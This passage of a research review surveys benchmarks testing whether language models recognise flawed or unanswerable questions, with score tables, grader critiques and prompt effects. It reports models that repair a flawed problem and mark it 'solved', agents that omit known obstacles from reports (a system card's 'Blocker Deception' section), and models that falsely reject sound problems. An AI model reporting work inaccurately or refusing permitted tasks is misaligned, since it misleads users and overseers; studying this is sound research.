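All 11 models did worst with the pooled list and best with the printed option. But ten of them also rejected more questions whose answer was present when given the printed option than when given the pooled list. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly rejected 27 percent of these questions instead of 14 percent, and Qwen3-8B rejected 19 percent instead of none.

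The pooled test gave the following percentages on four other benchmarks: RACE (school reading exams), C-Eval (Chinese exams), MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

| Model | RACE | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 24 | 31 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22 | 38 | 57 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52 | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 96 | 97 | 99 |

Nine open-weight models answered at least 96 percent of medical questions with images whose correct option had been removed. A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how often it answers such questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right on 75 percent of the QuALITY questions that kept their correct option, but Flash-Lite answered far more of the questions without one.

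The high rates come partly from the protocol. Eltahir and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the lowest level, and required immediate replies. Kim and Jung's results suggest that this can have a large effect. When they told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to answer without any explanation, its rate of wrong selections on solved mathematics questions rose from 14 to 70 percent. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, probably because it can reason before it writes its reply. Qwen3-8B answered nearly all the pooled questions that had no correct option. But when it could reason, it made wrong selections on only 11 percent of Kim and Jung's questions, excluding the fifth of its replies that never finished.

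### Abstaining when the correct option is there

Kim and Jung never offered ABSTAIN when the correct option was listed. Their main instruction may therefore have helped models detect that the answer was missing, or it may just have made them more likely to abstain on any question.

For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic and gave them to eight recent models at high reasoning effort. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a fourth wrong option in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering".

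When the correct answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49 percent of the questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent. Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74 percent of the questions that had no correct option, but most of those abstentions would have happened even if the correct answer had been listed.

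The models probably didn't know many of these specialised findings, and the abstention option covers "I don't know" as well as "none of these is right". A model that doesn't know the answer cannot tell the two versions apart. Unlike Kim and Jung, Wilcox and colleagues did not limit the comparison to questions that each model could answer, so the small increase doesn't show that the models would overlook a missing answer they knew. A test combining the two designs would offer abstention in both versions and count only questions that the model can also answer without a list.

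## How often do models recognise a question that cannot be answered?

Deleting an answer option leaves the question itself sound. When the question is flawed, published recognition rates range from 0 to 99 percent. Rates can vary widely even for a single model, as with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which rejected 84 percent of one set of flawed mathematics questions and 4 percent of another.

### Twenty datasets and one judge

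AbstentionBench covers the widest range of defects, from false premises to facts that may have changed since a model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining is sometimes the right reply. They made three more datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, among them the full versions of the shortened problems.

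Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Abstentions include "I don't know", requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and balanced accounts of a disputed matter. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels. Of the replies it labelled as abstentions, 86 percent were abstentions (precision), and it found 83 percent of all abstentions (recall). GPT-4o had a higher precision of 96 percent but a lower recall of 77 percent, so using it would have produced lower abstention rates for the same replies.

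The judge also sees a label stating whether the model should abstain. Its instructions warn that the label can be wrong, but in unclear cases the label could still bias the judge towards deciding that the model did what it should, which would make every model look better.

The table shows averages across all the datasets for eight of the 20 models, in percent.

| Model | Correct on sound questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
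|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B plus reasoning training) | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B plus reasoning training) | 81 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. Models were almost perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out the patient's details. Model size made little difference. The 405-billion-parameter Llama abstained only 2 percentage points more often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

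### What reasoning training changed

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 percent on average. The figure is in percentage points and averages two pairs of models, with abstention falling by 28 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Llama 3.3. As a share of the original rates, the drop is about a third. Both models became more accurate on answerable questions, so the training had not simply failed.

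Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Two other results suggest that how much reasoning training reduces abstention depends on how developers do it. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained almost as often as GPT-4o. The final stage of Tülu 3's training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points.

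Both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to question incorrect assumptions. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, did not fall significantly.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of six families of open-weight models, with similar results. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while in four of the six families the ordinary versions were better at abstaining.

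They also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. Every reasoning model did worse than the people. The comparison somewhat favours the people because they had seen examples of both types and first had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", whereas the models wrote free replies.

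### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, focused on questions that lack a necessary premise. They took school mathematics problems from GSM8K, deleted one number at random from each, and had people remove any that were still solvable. For harder competition problems, they chose the premise to delete by hand, producing fewer than 60 questions. They also swapped the final questions between simple word problems, so that a story about cookies might end with a question about how many pencils somebody has.

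The first three columns of figures show the percentage of flawed questions that each model rejected. The fourth shows how often it rejected the original, sound GSM8K questions, and the last gives the average length of its replies to flawed and sound GSM8K questions.

| Model | Swapped question | GSM8K | Competition problems | Sound GSM8K | Tokens, flawed / sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99 | 56 | 31 | 0.3 | 838 / 348 |
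| GPT-4o | 96 | 47 | 15 | 0.5 | 202 / 212 |
| o3-mini | 93 | 24 | 12 | 1.4 | 1,516 / 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 17 | 4 | 0.2 | 3,246 / 1,226 |
| s1.1 32B | 57 | 16 | 15 | 0.2 | 5,024 / 1,896 |

Every model in the table noticed a mismatched question far more often than a missing number. Most of the reasoning models rejected fewer flawed questions than GPT-4o and wrote much more when they failed to reject one. Their replies to flawed questions were two to four times as long as their replies to sound ones, and much of the extra text repeated earlier steps. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" an average of 94 times per reply to flawed GSM8K questions and 12 times per reply to sound ones.

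Again o1 is the exception, with the highest rejection rate in all three columns, so a model can reason at length and still notice a gap in the question. However, when Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer replies to GSM8K questions and rejected fewer of the flawed ones.

Those formulas contained undefined variables, as in "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" DeepSeek-R1 rejected 6 percent of them. When asked only for the value of the variable a, it generated thousands of tokens before answering 2. The formulas are weaker evidence than the word problems because a model that returns ln(a + b) unchanged has not clearly made a mistake.

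In *DNR Bench*, Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on 150 prompts designed to need little or no reasoning. On the 50 unanswerable prompts, GPT-4o passed 42 percent and DeepSeek-R1 passed none. But these scores count only replies within 1,000 tokens, so they partly measure brevity. With instructions and no length limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across all 150 prompts.

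### Problems that mathematicians got wrong

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used problems with accidental flaws, rather than flaws the tester had introduced deliberately by deleting a number. The benchmark consists of newly written mathematics problems and was developed for a South Korean government competition among AI developers. Reviewers rejected some submitted problems because they contained contradictions, lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer, and 99 of these became a separate Refusal set.

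A reply gets credit only if it states that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, or that something is missing, ideally with a short explanation. A specific answer gets no credit, and neither does a refusal that ignores the mathematics. "I don't know" would also fail here, although AbstentionBench counts it as an abstention.

The table compares the models' Refusal scores with their scores on two sets of problems that passed review: 340 Challenge problems at graduate or research level and 702 easier ones in Soohak-Mini. All scores are percentages averaged over three attempts.

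| Model | Refusal | Challenge | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5 | 9.6 | 63.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 11.3 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 | 15.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 26.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4 | 30.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.1 | 18.8 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4 | 18.4 | 70.7 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0 | 13.9 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6 | 5.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 51.4 |
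| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 8.0 | 56.2 |

GLM-5 ranks first on Refusal but ninth on Challenge, while Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on Challenge but fifth on Refusal. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without GLM-5, it rises to 0.58. With 99 questions, the sampling error is around 5 points, so the order of the models from second to sixth means little. Qwen3-235B's score is low even allowing for this error.

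The models were also inconsistent. GLM-5 diagnosed 74 percent of the flawed problems at least once in three attempts, but averaged only 49.5 percent. More computation helped models solve problems but did not help them diagnose flawed ones. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned harder and had more room to reason, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 19 to 30 percent, while the share of Refusal problems it diagnosed at least once fell from 61 to 56 percent. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model diagnosed 28 percent of Refusal problems at least once in three attempts, and the 235-billion-parameter model diagnosed 5 percent.

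The Refusal scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. GPT-5-mini grades ordinary answers by comparing the final answer with the key, without being given the question. If it also graded the Refusal set, it could detect that a model had claimed a flaw but might not reliably detect whether it was the right one. Son and colleagues also report no check of these verdicts against human ones.

The results also include no false-alarm rate, which would show how often a model rejects a sound problem. A model that rejects a sound Challenge problem gets a zero, just like one that makes an arithmetic mistake. The other scores do set an upper limit. GLM-5 solved 63 percent of Soohak-Mini, so it cannot have rejected more than 37 percent of those problems. The limit is much weaker on Challenge, where GLM-5 solved under 10 percent and could have rejected more than 90 percent.

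### Medical questions without the patient

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and deleted the case description, leaving only the final question and the options. It added an option saying there was not enough information, and the prompt advised choosing such an option where appropriate. Grok 4.3 still picked a medical answer 10 percent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15 percent, GPT-5.5 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 20 percent. All four had answered at least 92 percent of the original questions correctly.

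The same procedure was unreliable on a second exam, MedMCQA, because the questions are so short that the text left after the deletion was often enough to answer them. The models picked a medical answer 86 to 92 percent of the time, but many of these apparent failures were correct decisions to answer.

Afrasyab also cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the models acknowledged the gap. In an audit of 33 of the shortened prompts, 14 were still answerable. The results also depended on the judge. On a sample of 50 replies, four language models each rated between 66 and 84 percent as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians rated 52 and 70 percent that way. GPT-5.5 judged 14 percent of its own replies overconfident, but the other three models put the figure at 30 percent.

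A newer model did far worse. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions that all include "I don't know or cannot answer" as an option. Some of the questions are malformed, and 100 are about an invented organ. The answer key marks "I don't know" as correct for 162 questions, and GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6 percent of them.

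Based on a calculation from the published totals, the model got about 93 percent of all the other questions right, and the 148 questions it answered but should have declined made up 62 percent of its errors. It stated a probability of 90 percent or more for at least 91 of those 148 answers. Some of the answer keys may be debatable, since Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not recheck them and a malformed question can have an obvious intended meaning. Debatable keys are unlikely to explain a miss rate above 90 percent.

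Both tests included an option to abstain, but the models in Afrasyab's test missed at most a fifth of the questions. A question about a patient who is never described is clearly incomplete, whereas a question about an invented organ can read like any other exam question. Afrasyab's prompt also drew attention to the option to abstain.

### Planted flaws and warnings

The tests differ in where the flaw in a question came from, whether the prompt warned of it, and whether the test also measured behaviour on answerable questions. All three affect the result.

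| Test | Source of the flaw | Warning | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Planted and natural | Only in a separate experiment | Yes |
| Missing premises (Fan and colleagues) | Planted | None described | Paired, for two of the four sets |
| DNR Bench | Written to mislead | With and without | None |
| Soohak Refusal | Natural | None described | Separate sets, no false-alarm rate |
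| Licensing exam (Afrasyab) | Planted | Yes | Originals, without the option to abstain |
| MetaMedQA | Mostly planted | Option listed every time | Yes, with the same options |

A planted flaw can be easier to spot because the editing leaves traces, such as a question that doesn't fit its story or a message that stops in the middle of a word. A natural flaw comes from an author who believed the question was sound, so the wording contains few clues. This may be one reason why no model reached 50 percent on Soohak's Refusal set, but those problems are also much harder than school mathematics, and the scores don show how much each factor contributed. The faulty science questions that Ahn and colleagues collected also have natural flaws, while Yang and Wang's mechanics pairs contain planted flaws, with sound questions as controls.

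The effect of a warning is easier to isolate, because testers can give the same questions with and without one. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested six open-weight models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, in English and in French or Greek translation. When the prompt said only to solve the problem step by step, most models rejected few of the unsolvable ones. Two Qwen3 models did best, rejecting about 25 percent. Gemma 4 31B solved more of the solvable problems than either Qwen3 model, 61 percent in English, but rejected fewer of the unsolvable ones.

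When the prompt allowed the models to declare a problem unsolvable, all six rejected problems far more often. Some of the increase was indiscriminate. Two of the models were versions of Llama adapted to French and to Greek, and in those languages they rejected both solvable and unsolvable problems much more often.

Other tests show equally large effects. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gives models commands for robots that the models should decline, and a defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4 mini's average abstention from 12 to 82 percent. On the unanswerable prompts in DNR Bench, instructions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 12 to 82 percent and GPT-4o's from 42 to 98 percent.

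Warning a model that a question may be flawed tests how well it can find flaws when prompted to look. The rate measured without a warning is a better guide to ordinary use, because the person asking usually doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### Why a test needs sound questions

DNR Bench includes no answerable questions, so the gains from instructions there could mean that models got better at recognising unanswerable questions or just that they rejected more questions of any kind. Fan and colleagues can rule out the second explanation for their GSM8K results, because the models in their table rejected at most 1.4 percent of the original, answerable questions.

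Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the recognition rate gives a simple corrected score. A model that rejects every question scores 100 − 100 = 0, and a model that answers every question also scores 0. On the flawed GSM8K questions, the correction lowers GPT-4o's score only from 47 to 46. In the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, it lowers ChatGPT Astra's score from 74 to 11, because the model abstained almost as often when the correct option was listed.

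Averaging a refusal score with a solving score still rewards a model that calls every problem flawed. Son and colleagues propose a combined score, the mean of the Challenge and Refusal scores, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5 has the highest combined score, 51. A model that plausibly claimed that every problem was flawed would get 0 on Challenge and 100 on Refusal. Its combined score of 50 would place it second among the 11 models.

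AbstentionBench reports precision, which takes sound questions into account but also depends on what share of the test they make up. Suppose a model rejects 70 percent of the unanswerable questions, and 95 percent of its rejections are correct. If a test has 500 questions of each kind, the model wrongly rejects about 18 sound ones, or 4 percent. If the test has 900 unanswerable questions and 100 sound ones, a model with the same precision wrongly rejects about 33 sound ones, or a third.

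## Why do models answer questions they have noticed are flawed?

A model that answers a flawed question may have overlooked the flaw, or it may have found the flaw and answered anyway. Most recognition rates do not distinguish these cases, because the grader records only whether the model abstained. Yang and Wang did so in their mechanics test by having other language models check each answer counted as a miss for signs that the model had found the flaw.

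### A gauge reading that cannot be right

The 30 pairs of problems cover five types of structure, including beams, turbine disks and a curved strip that snaps from one shape to another. Two independent numerical methods had to agree to one part in a million on every numerical answer, and they confirmed that every flawed version was physically impossible. A third program, OpenSees, checked three of the five types, including all their planted flaws. Faulty answer keys are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The models worked without tools, and nothing in the prompt suggested that a problem might be flawed.

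In one pair, a steel beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. One load presses on it near the middle, and another, about four times as heavy, presses near the right end. The heavy load tips the beam, so the left end rises 3.49 millimetres off the bed. In the sound version, a gauge at that end shows this rise. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end 2.84 millimetres lower than before, which is impossible given the other data. Both versions have the same questions, such as how much of the beam touches the bed.

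Four models replied to the flawed version in four ways:

- GPT-6-Astra reported "cannot solve" and explained that the beam should rise by about 3.49 millimetres, which contradicts the gauge.
- Claude Fable 5.1 noted the same contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, calculated the answers for a lifted beam and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and gave answers for a beam in full contact with the bed.
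- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading as a given fact and built its answer on it.

Only GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem. The other three replies get the same score, although one of them contains a correct diagnosis.

### Twelve replies marked "solved"

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, received 90 flawed problems between them and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model repaired the problem, answered the repaired version and reported the original as solved.

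In eight of the repairs, the model set aside a gauge reading like the one above. In two others, the problem asked about the state of a beam after a load too great for it to carry, and Opus 5 instead used the greatest load the beam could carry. In the eleventh, the problem described a disk as still tight on its shaft although a spin test had loosened it, and Fable 5.1 gave the pressure as zero, which is correct for a loose disk. In the twelfth reply, which was not a repair, Opus 5 stated the flaw and then returned a number that no state of the beam could produce.

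A program that read only the status in these replies would miss the problem, though an engineer who read them in full would learn about it. The structured part of the answer also had a field for a reason, but the models mentioned the flaw there in only six of the 11 repairs. In the other five, the warning appeared only in the surrounding text.

The finding about repairs is fairly solid, because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the correct answers to the repaired problems. Their broader classification of missed flaws is less certain, because no human expert checked the labels. Two language models assigned them without knowing which model had written each reply, and they agreed on 94 percent of 232 cases. The repairs also come mostly from one type of problem, in which ignoring a single reading is an easy way to get an answer. On 20 pairs of simpler problems, the same three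 models missed 23 flaws and stated only 11 of them.

Older and smaller models more often failed to find the flaw. Opus 4.8 missed 23 of the 30 main flaws. It stated the flaw in eight of those replies, checked the relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion in six, and did neither in nine. When it stated the flaw, it usually still gave numbers for the impossible state. Sonnet 5 checked the relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion 14 times, and Haiku 4.5 left the flaw unexamined 21 times.

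### Joint success

Yang and Wang also gave the models 25 separate sound problems of the same five types. Across all 14 models, those that solved more of these tended to reject more of the 30 flawed problems, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 sound problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

A single score can cover both abilities by counting joint successes, which are pairs in which the model solves the sound version and rejects the flawed one. A model that answers every question or rejects every question has no joint successes. In the table, "flaw stated" counts the rejections that named the planted flaw and the cases where the model mentioned the flaw but did not reject the question.

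| Model | Separate problems solved (of 25) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Flaw stated (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) | Joint successes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 26 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
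| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

gpt-oss-120b rejected more flawed problems than Opus 4.8, but its rejections were the refusals to calculate described earlier. It solved none of the sound versions, so it has no joint successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 20 flawed problems but solved only half of the matching sound ones. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 sound versions but rejected the flawed versions of only five of those 25.

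A model can achieve joint success even if it rejects the flawed version for a bad reason. Measuring joint success also requires two replies per data point, which is slow when a single reply can take up to 45 minutes.

### The same test a day later

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three runs. When Yang and Wang ran it again about a day after the first round of testing, it rejected 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 sound versions, compared with 29 in the first run. Opus 4.8 went from 7 rejections to 9, so the seemingly clear improvement between the two versions almost disappeared.

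The prompts and the model's name were the same as before. Anthropic may have changed the model behind that name, or the model's results may vary more from run to run than the first three runs suggested. Yang and Wang could not tell which. They also did not classify the new replies, so nobody knows whether the 18 new misses stated the flaw.

Alongside this run, four models received a second version of the prompt. It replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to pick one of five defect types and name the flaw in a sentence. It did not tell the model to check the problem. The table shows the results with "cannot solve" first and "flawed" second.

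| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Sound versions solved | False alarms | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, the models rejected 105 of 106 flawed problems. (A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, and six of its 16 replies to flawed problems under the old format never arrived, so its gain is probably overstated.)

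Three of the models also solved fewer sound problems, a drop that a tester who looked only at rejections would have missed. False alarms explain only part of it, since Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer without rejecting any. Some of the drop could be chance, because there were so few problems. Joint successes rose sharply for three models and fell by one for Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve.

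### Faults that models find when asked

Ahn and colleagues compared how often models recognise flaws in a question when simply given it and when prompted to look for them. They used 1,000 of their student-written science questions that both annotators had judged flawed. One prompt gave just the question. A second added a hint telling the model to state what prevented a valid answer if it could not answer because of issues in the question. A third asked directly whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer. The table gives the percentage of questions whose flaws each model recognised.

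| Model | Question alone | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 28 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 25 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 40 | 95 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 49 | 88 |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference a gap between knowing and acting. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The set contains only flawed questions, so some of the 95 percent for Qwen2.5 may reflect a tendency to agree that a question has a problem.

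They then read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which the model found the fault when asked directly but did not mention it when answering. In about 35 percent, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. One question asks how many club cards are left if there are 543 at the start and Jake takes 561 of them, then returns 111. GPT-4 answered 93. When asked directly, it pointed out that Jake could not hold more cards than there were.

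In about 25 percent of cases, GPT-4 answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. One question about how enthalpy applies to metallurgy included the false statement that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same. GPT-4 explained enthalpy but did not correct the false statement.

Ahn and colleagues attribute another 12 percent to a preference for replies that look helpful, such as a fluent answer to a garbled question about rock layers. This last category is more of a guess, because a fluent answer looks the same whether the model ignored the flaw or failed to detect it.

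To address this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B to start each reply with a marker that commits it to either diagnosing the question or answering it. The training examples came from the model's own replies to the direct question and to the plain one. Recognition of flawed questions without a hint rose from 11 to 68 percent, while accuracy on GPQA stayed at 34 percent. This suggests the model already had much of the necessary ability but lacked a step at which to use it.

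A second version, trained on GPT-4's replies, recognised 43 percent of the faults. On a set of ordinary questions about causation, however, the extra step led it to give a diagnosis instead of an answer in 13 percent of its replies.

### Doubts that do not last

Testers can look for when a reasoning model considers a question unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* with five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. One original problem defines an operation on two numbers as a²/b and asks for the value of an expression that uses it. The altered version leaves out the definition.

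The prompt told these models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem was unsolvable or lacked information. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of replies that ended in each way.

| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | No conclusion within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18 | 29 | 53 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22 | 23 | 54 |
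| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52 | 17 | 31 |

The most common failure of all five models was to keep writing until they reached the length limit, often while returning to the same doubt about the question. A grader that records only whether a model abstained counts such a reply as a missed flaw, although the model never answered.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed replies at natural breaks and asked for an immediate answer. During these interruptions, models correctly abstained on 19 to 47 percent of the questions for which they had originally invented an answer, and on 53 to 85 percent of those for which they had never reached a conclusion.

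When Liu and colleagues instead asked why the question was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation for 81 to 99 percent of the questions. But that wording told the models that the question was flawed. The result shows that they can find a flaw when told there is one, but not that they had already found it.

The interruptions are better evidence, though a model had several chances to say "I don't know" on each question. In replies that ended with an invented answer, it did so at only 6 to 37 percent of the interruptions, depending on the model, compared with 70 to 87 percent in replies that ended in a correct abstention. The paper's title is therefore too strong for many of these cases. The models seem to have considered that the question might be unanswerable and then answered anyway.

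Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and, for most of the models, passed 80 percent by the end, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So information about whether a question is answerable is present in some form, but this doesn't show that the model can use it. The classifier may also be responding partly to traces of the editing that made the questions unanswerable.

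As a remedy, their system ends the reasoning when the classifier indicates that a question is probably unanswerable. It then inserts a statement to that effect and an instruction to write "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on missing information. On a checked set of 284 unanswerable problems, correct abstention rose from 17 to 61 percent for the weakest model and from 54 to 78 percent for the strongest. Accuracy on 284 answerable problems changed by at most 2.5 points.

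The inserted text matters more than the interruption. When the system ended the reasoning early without inserting the text, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30 percent of the unanswerable problems, up from 17 percent. A model that has to stop while uncertain will often produce an answer.

### Why the answer comes anyway

One possible explanation is the scoring incentives discussed earlier, under which a model earns nothing for correctly saying that a question is flawed. This fits all three studies, but none of them tested it. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 went from 12 rejections to 30 when only the reply format changed. Training may set a model's default behavior, but a small change to the prompt can override it.

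Models may also answer because the user asked them to. Yang and Wang cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests that they knew to be wrong. Explicit permission to refuse made some of the models refuse more often. The hint that Ahn and colleagues added also helped, raising recognition by 11 to 29 points. But permission is not always enough. The small reasoning models had permission throughout and still failed on 48 to 82 percent of the problems.

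The reply format is the best-supported explanation for the recent models in the mechanics test. A model that has solved a repaired problem has a reason not to report "cannot solve", because it did solve something, and "flawed" describes the situation better. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 stated the flaw in every problem they missed in the first round, and both rejected every flawed problem once they could answer "flawed".

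Better wording cannot explain the change in Opus 4.8, which stated only half of the flaws in the first round but rejected all 30 with the new format. The list of possible defects probably made the model look for one. An earlier experiment on nine of the pairs suggests the same. Five Claude models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with the original prompt, 43 with an added instruction to check the problem, and 43 with just the new format. These runs took place on different days, and given how much Opus 5 varied, the comparison is only suggestive.

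### When a repair helps and when it misleads

Repairing a faulty question is often helpful, though all of these explanations treat the answer as a failure. People constantly correct each other's slips without comment, and a model that stopped at every misprint would be tiresome. OpenAI describes it as a strength of GPT-6 Astra that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks the user questions when the answers could change the outcome.

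Some replies that researchers count as errors are good answers by this standard. One question in Ahn and colleagues' collection asks how many swimming pools a giraffe could fill with the water it drinks in ten years, at 50 litres a day, without giving the size of a pool. Their trained model answered about 0.91, based on a pool of 200,000 litres, which they list as an unjustified assumption. But the reply was more useful than "I don't know" because it included the pool size, so a reader with a different pool in mind can redo the calculation in seconds.

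Repairing a flawed question is risky when the user could have meant more than one thing. For the rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30, the sides are 4 and 6 if the area is a misprint for 24, but 5 and 6 if the perimeter is a misprint for 22. If a model replies only "4 and 6", the user can't tell that it chose between two plausible corrections.

The gauge problem has the same weakness. It is natural to drop the gauge reading in a textbook exercise, where it is the figure that doesn't fit, but on a real beam it would be the only measurement. When a measurement contradicts a calculation, the calculation often doesn't match the real beam, perhaps because a load is in a different place or the bed behaves differently. A model that sets the reading aside and reports "solved" has discarded the evidence that something was wrong. All five repairs that the models disclosed only in prose were of this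 kind.

The user is worst off when the model repairs the question without saying so. Ahn and colleagues found that their trained model still did this with quantities that had an impossible sign. One question asks how many gears a robot arm can carry if small ones weigh −2 kilograms and large ones −5, and the model answered as though the weights were positive. Whoever wrote the question almost certainly meant that, but a user who had made the same sign error in a larger calculation would not have learned about it from the answer.

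Agents can also fail to report problems they have run into. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, quoted secondhand from Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

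Leaving an obstacle out of a finished report is more serious than most of the repairs in the mechanics test, because the reader has no reason to look for it. In most of those repairs, Fable 5.1 at least told the reader that the gauge reading did not fit.

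## How often are benchmark questions themselves at fault?

Yang and Wang deliberately put flaws in their mechanics problems, but benchmark writers also introduce flaws by accident. Audits of three demanding benchmarks suggest that about 26 to 42 percent of their items had a fault that could affect the score. A model that says one of these items has no answer may still be wrong, because many of the faults are in the answer key rather than the question.

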